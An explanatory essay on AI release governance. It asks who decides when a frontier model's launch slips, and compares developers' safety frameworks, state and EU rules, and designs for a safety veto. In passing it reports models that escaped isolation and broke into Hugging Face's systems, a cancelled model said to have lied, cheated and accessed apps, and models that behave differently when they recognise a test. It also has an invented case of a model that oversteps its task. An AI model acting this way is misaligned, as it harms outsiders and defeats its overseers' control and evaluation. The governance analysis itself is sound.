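# Who decides when an AI release slips: safety reviewers, research leaders, commercial managers or the board

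## What has to be decided when a release date slips

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They often set a release date for a new model before they have finished testing it, and sometimes they find that they cannot meet the date under the conditions they agreed beforehand. When this happens, which is called a milestone slip, someone has to decide whether to wait, release less than planned, release anyway or abandon the model.

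Makers of ordinary software face similar choices, but some of the conditions for releasing an AI model exist to protect outsiders, because a model that is good at breaking into computers, or that tends to go beyond its instructions, can hurt people who never bought it. Among those with a say in the decision, safety reviewers look for dangers, and the research lead is the executive responsible for training the model and judging whether it is technically ready. The revenue organisation consists of the sales, product and commercial managers, whose success depends on growth and income. Much of the argument about who should decide is about whether the revenue organisation may overrule an objection from safety or research, and how that power affects decisions.

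### From training to public release

In training, a model first learns from a very large body of data, then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. After training, the company's own staff use the model, and then the public does. The model must pass a safety review, called a safety gate, before it moves to each new stage. OpenAI described its version of this sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it, as EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

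During the research stage, OpenAI trains frontier models with no internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors all their activity, so that safety does not depend on the model behaving well, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff use removes much of that containment by giving the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this move as a large change in risk. Before staff can use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and whether monitors can catch it when it misbehaves.

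Staff use also tests a model and can reveal problems that formal evaluations miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures its existing evaluations did not capture. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Public release brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI therefore runs further tests, uses outside testers for its most capable models and publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it performed on safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on internal use, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model, and includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research.

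The last weeks of this process can be tight. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological misuse, gave its dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access and four days after the final report. If a problem had turned up in the second week, there would have been little time to retrain the model before launch.

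### Where the dates come from

The testing sequence doesn't produce a calendar date. Dates mostly come from elsewhere, and moving some has more serious consequences than moving others.

A company books a conference hall and invites the audience before it knows how a model's final tests will go. Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that observers expected several announcements at the September 2026 DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer event in San Francisco. If a model isn't ready, the company can present something else. A customer contract is harder to change, because the customer may have planned its own product around the model and may be owed money if the model is late.

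Rivals' launches create deadlines that nobody inside the company controls. Releases come fast. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counted GPT-6 Astra and then the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models from OpenAI within a single month. OpenAI has argued that a developer that pauses alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Investors add less specific pressure. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), whose main claim OpenAI disputes. Investors may not hold the company to an exact date, but a missed launch gives them a reason to doubt the growth they are paying for.

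### Why a date slips

Sometimes a release slips because the model is not good enough. It does not improve on its predecessor, or it makes too many mistakes in the work customers want from it, and the research lead asks for more training. This is the most common cause of delay and usually the least controversial, since commercial managers do not want to sell a disappointing model either.

A second cause is a safety test that the model fails, or one whose result nobody can interpret with confidence. When the model fails, the company has a problem to fix, but an inconclusive result leaves people arguing about the test. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI described three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledged that each has limits. In a fixed evaluation, for example, a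 model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A pass can therefore make the model look safer than it is, and people who dislike a failing result can usually find a plausible reason to question it.

A release may also slip because the company lacks adequate security or computing capacity. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, as SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had broken out of isolation during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra might have hacking abilities at the highest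 level in OpenAI's rules. Better security also takes up computing capacity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

A late model is not necessarily a deficient one, since the Astra release slipped partly because the model was stronger than the existing safeguards allowed for.

Finally, a government may ask for delay. OpenAI has called for public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for government measures that help safety keep pace with capability (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). If an official evaluator needs another fortnight, no executive at the developer controls that part of the timetable. The company can decide only whether to comply, and only if the request isn't legally binding.

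### Five ways to respond

The company can keep the requirement and delay the release, but this helps only if somebody uses the time to repair the model or get better evidence. OpenAI delayed Astra in August, pausing parts of the work but saying it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

The company can release the model to fewer users. OpenAI already runs restricted-access programmes for cyber defence and the life sciences, giving stronger capabilities only to vetted specialists, 日本時事新聞 reported. A restricted launch keeps the original date for some customers and limits who can misuse the model. It protects much less against a model that misbehaves on its own, since a vetted user can encounter that fault as easily as anyone else.

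Releasing with more safeguards leaves the model unchanged and strengthens the controls around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitors that interrupt the model's actions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, and the system card followed two days later. Astra therefore went through two of the five responses, first a wait and then a launch under tighter controls.

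The company can also lower the requirement. Axios reported that in February Anthropic softened an earlier agreement to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. Developers generally leave themselves room for such changes. METR, an independent evaluator, lists both conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some revisions are sensible, because a requirement can rest on a bad test. But a company that revises its rules while they are holding up a model will struggle to convince outsiders that it didn't revise them to release that model. Releasing a model that fails an unchanged requirement has much the same effect as lowering the requirement for that model alone.

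The last response is to cancel the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October debut.

### Three questions that one date runs together

A launch date combines three separate judgements and makes them look like one. The first is whether the model does its job well and reliably enough to be ready. This is a technical question, and the research lead is the natural person to answer it. The second is whether the model is safe enough, given the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The third is when to launch, which also depends on customers, competitors, money and the downsides of delay.

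The answers can differ. A model may do everything its customers want but fail on safety, or be safe but not good enough to sell. Even after a model is approved on both counts, the company may delay the launch by a week for purely commercial reasons.

The order of the questions also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation usually sets criteria for acceptable risk first, then analyses the risk and judges it against those criteria, then reduces it until it is acceptable. In that sequence, the launch date depends on when this work is finished. A date announced in advance also determines how long the testers have, and so how much anyone can know when the safety question comes up. Some developers want to make that question more structured by using safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system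 is safe enough for a stated use.

### Who can stop a release

A company can assign different questions to different people, but it then needs a rule for what happens when those people disagree. People often confuse the terms for these arrangements.

A *binding veto* stops a release until whoever issued it withdraws it or a named higher body reverses it. An *advisory objection* is a recommendation against release that the decision-maker may reject. An *override* is a decision to proceed despite a veto or an objection. The *decision owner* is the named person or body that makes the final choice and answers for it.

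Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. On that wording, the group's objections are advisory and leadership owns the decision.

Economists who study organisations distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide on paper, from *real authority*, actual control over what is decided. A board may have the formal right to stop a launch but no real authority, because it sees only the summary that management prepared the evening before. A safety team may never use its veto if its members expect a refusal to end their careers. Reviewers can also influence a release without a veto. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external biological filters switched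 off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The testers had found a specific problem early enough for the company to act on it.

### A launch announced for 1 October

In this invented case, a frontier developer has announced a new model for 1 October. On 24 September, the model misses an alignment requirement because, in testing, it goes beyond the task a user has set more often than the company's own limit allows.

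The research lead believes her team can correct the fault and wants three more weeks, which would move the launch to 15 October. The safety reviewers have no preferred date, but before any public release they want the model to meet the requirement and a new test to confirm it. The head of sales wants to launch on 1 October. His team has signed customers for that day, and some of them have scheduled their own products around it. He points out that the model performed well in everything those customers tried. The board knows the announced date but has not heard about the test. The chief executive must answer by the end of 25 September.

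All five responses are open to her. Waiting would move the release to 15 October at the earliest, and later if the new test goes badly. She could serve only the customers who have signed, but they plan to give the model the most work. Engineers could add a monitor that halts the model when it strays from its task, but nobody has tried it on this model yet. Lowering the limit would take one meeting. Cancelling would write off the training costs, and so far nobody has proposed it.

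Her colleagues also disagree about facts that she cannot check in a day. The head of sales suspects that the test exaggerates a fault customers would hardly notice. The reviewers reply that the test may understate the fault, since real tasks run longer than the test did. The research lead's figure of three weeks is an estimate. The company has also never settled whether the reviewers' refusal is binding or advisory.

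## What developers' published rules say about who approves a release

The invented developer had never settled whether its reviewers could stop a launch or only advise against it. Most real frontier developers answer this in their published safety frameworks, which also set out how they test models and which safeguards they require at each level of danger. At OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, executives make the final decision after hearing from reviewers. For a long time, Anthropic split the decision between its chief executive and an officer responsible for its safety policy. Google DeepMind assigns it to an internal governance body, and xAI named nobody in its 2025 framework.

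### OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025 deals only with harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. A model counts as "High" if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and as "Critical" if it would create a new kind of danger.

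Staff at OpenAI first run automated tests and record the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. If a model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The head of preparedness oversees much of the testing. When OpenAI advertised that job in December 2025, the duties included running capability evaluations and working with research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

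After reading the reports, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, but it cannot stop a release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to disrupt launches as little as possible while still reducing the risk. The group does make the final decision on whether to approve the descriptions of how each harm might happen and, in doubtful cases, on whether the framework covers a model.

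OpenAI's framework gives the power to approve a release to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any question on which the group needs a final answer. Leadership may also decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a launch by withholding its advice. The board may reverse leadership's decisions. The chair of the board's safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

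OpenAI's framework assigns commercial managers no role in this procedure but does not exclude them. The chief executive may designate anyone to make the final decision, which could include a head of sales.

An override may also be hard to recognise. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the person who wants to launch also judges whether they do. A chief executive can reject the group's advice without admitting to breaking the rule, by concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may never learn that the group disagreed. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for deploying the model, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

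In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI commits to withholding any model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level. It must also record why it considers a released model's risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. An American and an Irish subsidiary are responsible for compliance, and the Irish company's directors oversee risk for European purposes. On who approves a release, however, the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when it announced the new text. The chief executive therefore still makes the decision.

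OpenAI's later publications mostly concern checks at earlier stages, such as the review before staff use described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes requiring structured safety documents before frontier reinforcement learning continues. These checks give the decision owner more evidence, but they don't by themselves give the people who run them a veto.

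This division of authority could still change. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the text, written largely in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Under the 2025 wording, the chief executive in the invented case could launch on 1 October against her reviewers' advice, and only the board could reverse her decision.

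### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy also created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to see that the company followed it.

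Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on the safeguards around it. The chief executive and this officer then decided together whether the safeguards were good enough and whether to deploy the model. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The officer also had to check that major commercial contracts were consistent with the policy.

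Since the officer had to approve deployment, a refusal should have stopped it. That is closer to a binding veto than anything in OpenAI's rules, though the policy had no procedure for a disagreement between the two decision-makers. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, so the person responsible for safety approval was also a research leader, not a reviewer from outside the research organisation.

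An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed the company to proceed when safeguards were late. If a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were. Executives could therefore approve substitute measures without overruling anyone.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, and by July it had reached version 3.4, the latest on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. The main document for judging safety is now the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers the combined danger from all its deployed models. In some circumstances outside experts must review it. They see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. Their comments could embarrass the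 company, but commenting does not give them the power to withhold approval. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also list a separate review before staff start using a model.

A report on all models every few months suits the way companies now work, because they release models often and use them heavily in-house. It is less useful for settling a dispute over one launch date, because it may come out months before or after that launch.

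Executives can use their discretion to delay as well as to proceed. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic made explicit that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

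### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies wrote less about procedure in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's was the strictest on paper. Once a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels, developers had to prepare a safety case. The model could go on general release only after an "appropriate" governance body found the case adequate, which gave that body a binding veto. An earlier version of the framework named several internal councils that might fill this role, including an AGI Safety Council. But Google did not explain in the framework who sits on these councils or how they vote, so it is unclear whether safety specialists or product executives control them.

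Meta described a more ordinary management process, in which research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed, assessed the remaining risk, and the company's leadership then asked for more work or approved the release. Product staff therefore helped produce the assessment that leadership relied on. This is useful because they know how customers will use the model, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

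At Microsoft, staff sent test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme. These executives were not sales managers, but they could delegate the safety decision. The recommendation had to argue that the model's safeguards were adequate and that its benefits outweighed its residual risk, whereas OpenAI asks its advisory group only about risk.

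xAI, the developer of Grok, said in August 2025 that it intended to appoint a risk owner for each main area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A risk owner has to reduce a particular danger. xAI did not say whether that person could stop a launch, or who would decide if the risk owner and the product team disagreed.

These companies wrote the texts compared here before January 2026, when California's frontier AI law began requiring large developers to publish frameworks and keep them up to date. Details may therefore have changed.

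| Developer and text | Who reviews | Who decides | Safety body's objection | Commercial staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Advisory | No role, but the chief executive may designate anyone |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | Responsible Scaling Officer, using staff reports | Chief executive and the officer together | Binding in effect, if the officer refuses | No role in approval; the officer checks major contracts |
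| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Governance body | The same body | Binding on paper | Membership not given |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research or product teams and other reviewers | Leadership | Advisory | Product teams help assess risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Executives for AI governance or their delegates | Advisory | No role given |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not named | Not specified | No role given |

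None of these companies explicitly allows its commercial managers to overrule a safety objection. Where the objection is only advisory, however, they just need to persuade the executive who decides. That executive is usually responsible for the company's growth as well as its safety.

### How the frameworks score on governance

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Those on decision-making included a named owner for each main risk, a management committee that meets regularly to discuss risk, a defined protocol for go/no-go decisions, and a procedure for escalating incidents.

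Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Two of the most common failings were not stating in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate and not defining the capabilities at which it would pause development. Both omissions matter when a date slips. If nobody has set the acceptable risk beforehand, the executive who decides on the launch effectively sets it then.

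The researchers scored only documents, so a careful company with unwritten habits would do badly, while a company that ignored its own excellent protocol would do well. The decision-making criteria also reward clear responsibility more than any particular choice of who decides. A developer could earn credit for a precise go/no-go protocol under which the head of sales makes the final decision. The scores are therefore good evidence that most companies had left the procedure vague, but weak evidence about whether a safety veto would work better.

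### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe their internal governance practices and explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers still choose who makes that decision. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

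SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company could therefore be penalized for overriding its safety reviewers if its framework gave them a binding veto, but it could lawfully reject their advice if it had promised only to listen to them. Because of this difference, some lawyers will advise clients to promise less in their frameworks.

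The detailed approval rules may lie partly outside the text that California can enforce. OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the approval rules in the *Preparedness Framework*, but whether that reference makes them enforceable is an open legal question.

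The original version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to restricting releases. Legislators had voted to forbid deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to require developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Under the original text, the company would still have initially judged whether the risk was unreasonable.

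The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in assigning responsibility within companies. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They also agree to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and providing assurance that the risk management works.

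A developer can comply with the European rules by making its head of research or head of product the owner of a risk, as long as another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it and has no responsibility for research or product development. A commercial executive can therefore own the risk. The monitoring executive needs independence and resources, but does not need a veto.

None of the three instruments requires a company to give any person or committee the power to block a release. The European code allows a release only if its risk is acceptable, but the company itself decides whether it is. A reviewer who objects and is overruled has no right under the code to stop the launch.

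### Amending a requirement instead of overriding it

A company can amend a requirement it finds inconvenient, and then release the model under the new rule without anyone having to override the old one. The person who approves amendments is often the same person who approves releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides, as with a launch.

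Safety leaders, the heads of security and compliance, the general counsel and executive leadership may all propose changes to OpenAI's legal framework, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents important changes to a board committee and to the Irish directors for oversight, and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. OpenAI could therefore amend a requirement, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons afterwards.

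Anthropic has revised its policy more often and more openly than most developers, and its record shows how a company can loosen its own rules without any bad intent. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page in October 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months and gave a reasonable technical explanation, that the shorter one led to rushed and less reliable testing. In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. That change made the requirement easier just as the company had to meet it.

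The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. On 10 February Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which separated the protections Anthropic would pursue whatever its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also began publishing a safety roadmap whose goals it described as public targets, not "hard commitments". The earlier promise to pause had depended on Anthropic meeting requirements by itself, and many of the most demanding requirements became recommendations for the industry.

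Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge and still nobody could show that it was dangerous. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

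The first reason does not justify weakening a commitment to pause, because Anthropic had been handling ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it reported that this had worked without undue burden. The third reason is harder to answer. A company that must stop until it achieves something impossible will stop indefinitely, while its rivals may continue. But the original policy had promised a pause in exactly that situation, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when it could see that it might soon have to keep it.

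In its favour, Anthropic made the change in advance, published its reasons and promised to report the gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry. No model that it acknowledged had crossed a threshold was awaiting approval. An override inside a company can be far less visible, particularly if nobody publishes the reviewers' advice. But an amendment applies to every later model and removes the rule reviewers would have cited, whereas an override affects one model and leaves the rule in place for the next dispute. Counting only overrides therefore misses some cases in which commercial or competitive pressure prevailed.

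A company can also leave a requirement unwritten until a model needs it. Anthropic had intentionally left its higher safety levels largely undefined. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a "Critical" model, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it while OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and described the safeguards such a model required in the same announcement, *Path to Astra*. The people who set that standard knew which model it would apply to first and that the company wanted to release it.

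## The case for giving a safety body a binding veto

People who favour a safety veto doubt that a company can fairly judge a model it is waiting to release. They argue that a bad release does most of its damage outside the company, and that those who gain from a launch tend to read doubtful evidence in its favour. Those who gain can also ignore advice, and have the strongest reason to do so when the most money depends on launching. Supporters of a veto therefore conclude that somebody who does not gain from the launch must be able to stop it.

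### How well the argument holds

A hospital that loses its records to a hacker using an AI model may never have dealt with the model's developer. But developers can be harmed too, as when the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A veto over releases would not have prevented this, since nobody had released anything. Companies also fear lawsuits, and Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that preventing accidents is one way to avoid being sued.

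That fear protects less well against the largest harms. A company cannot lose more than it owns, but the harms that the *Preparedness Framework* covers could cost outsiders more than that. For ordinary faults, such as errors in a customer's spreadsheet, the customer can complain or leave. The argument for a veto is therefore much stronger for severe dangers than for quality.

The claim about biased judgement has some support from banking. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who found that banks had historically rewarded staff for choosing profit over reducing risk when the two conflicted. This is evidence about managers' incentives, and only indirectly about how they interpret test results.

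Reviewers also have incentives. A safety officer takes the blame for a disaster, but few people thank her for a launch that goes well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, mentions surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A nervous reviewer could protect herself similarly by refusing launches. Taking the decision away from people who profit from launches may therefore replace a bias towards launching with a bias towards delay. Supporters of a veto accept this because a company can still release a delayed model later, whereas some kinds of harm are irreversible. The merits of a veto depend on how often unsafe launches and needless delays happen, and how much harm each does.

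Advice sometimes works, as SecureBio's did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI could fix that problem quickly and had little reason to resist. A veto matters when executives have heard an objection and still want to launch. It may also make earlier warnings more effective, since Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a warning has little force if its recipient knows that no order will follow. A research lead who could face a refusal in the final week has good reason to answer the reviewers' questions early.

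Even if these arguments for a veto are right, directors, a regulator or outside inspectors could hold it instead of a safety team inside the company. An internal team can watch the model throughout training and decide within days, which outsiders would find difficult. But the company pays the team's members, and they may own its shares, so they gain from launches too.

### One officer, several reviewers or a fixed pass mark

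A company can give the veto to one safety officer, which makes decisions quick and makes it clear who refused. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer came close to having this power under the company's former rules. But a determined chief executive then has to wear down or replace only one person. The route of appeal matters just as much, because the veto is only advisory if appeals go to the same chief executive who wants to launch.

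In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the first version of OpenAI's rules, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed spreading the power among four groups: the team that tests the models, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. All four would have to approve any potentially risky deployment, and any continued development past a checkpoint. Each would also have a "big red button" to halt work immediately in an emergency, until the company had time to think. He expected the groups to leave reasonable decisions to the leadership and to save refusals for serious cases.

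Under this plan, anyone pushing for a launch would have to win over four groups instead of one. Each additional veto also adds a chance of stopping a safe model. The four groups provide less protection than four independent checks would, because they all rely on the same tests. If the testing team misses a fault, the other three will probably miss it too.

OpenAI has since adopted a unanimity rule for part of its work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI was then putting into practice. The training team prepares a safety case, a different team member writes a dissent pointing out flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can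 veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

These vetoes apply to training, so they don't change the chief executive's power over public releases. They do show that a frontier developer with much to lose from delay is willing to let one senior person stop expensive work. Research leaders outnumber the head of safety among the reviewers, but approval must be unanimous, so any one reviewer can block training.

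Because a single refusal can block a release, a reviewer who dislikes the model, or the executive behind it, could also obstruct it by repeatedly asking for one more test. The usual remedy is a time limit, but the company must then decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval, which lets the product team force a release by handing over the evidence late, or as refusal, which lets the reviewers block it by doing nothing. A better rule would start the time limit when the evidence is complete and send any unresolved dispute straight to a named appeal body. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar, in which a concern passes from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. They would also allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

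The company can instead fix the pass mark before anyone tests the model, so that refusing a release is largely a matter of applying a rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical researchers who write down what will count as success before a trial begins. Nobody then has to argue for a delay in the last week. People still have to use judgement to choose the mark, run the test and decide whether the result is valid, but they can make the most important choice, the mark itself, before they know whom it will inconvenience.

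Engineers may also work towards the pass mark and neglect the danger it is meant to guard against. Mowshowitz worried that a company would adjust a model until it technically passed and then treat it as safe. Pass marks go out of date, so a company has to be able to change them. Whoever holds the veto should have to approve each change, so that nobody can get round a refusal by changing the mark.

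False alarms are the main drawback of this design, since any strict limit will sometimes stop a harmless model. An agreed procedure for repeating a disputed test would catch some of them. It should cap the number of attempts, because a team that may retake a noisy test as often as it likes will eventually pass.

### Where a veto fits among the three lines of defence

Many companies already divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first is the managers who make and sell the product, who must also manage the risks it creates. The second is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help those managers and challenge their work. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

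Schuett worked out who would fill these roles at an AI company. The first line would run from the heads of individual research projects and products up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would lead most of the second. The third would be an internal audit team independent of management. Smaller AI laboratories did not usually have such a team when he was writing. Outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who can report to them directly.

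None of the three lines is an obvious place for a veto. The first line contains the people whose judgement the veto is meant to check. If the auditors in the third line approved launches, they would later have to audit their own approvals. Schuett counts a legal or compliance team as second-line only if it has no power to decide. That restriction is sensible because if a risk officer must approve every launch, product managers may stop looking for dangers themselves and assume the officer will find them.

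The most workable arrangement gives the risk officer the veto, keeps the first line responsible for the AI model's safety, and sends appeals to the board. Internal audit then examines a sample of past decisions, including approvals. Responsibility can easily be lost between the lines, and Schuett quotes the criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A company that adopts this arrangement should therefore say plainly that it has changed the standard model of risk management.

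In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence about internal audit alone, including a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey was small, recorded only perceptions, and is not evidence about vetoes.

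### What makes a reviewer independent

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing a reviewer's independence by asking who can fire her and who pays her pension. Few people inside an AI company are independent by that standard. Members of OpenAI's advisory group, for example, depend on the company's leadership for reappointment.

Their own proposal goes further than an internal veto by placing an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as employees and the power to stop a short, published list of actions. The list would include releasing a model above a stated level of capability and letting agents operate outside their isolated environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that no developer paid its own inspectors directly. The person who could stop a release would not report to the chief executive. Similarly,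 NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that astronauts' lives depend on.

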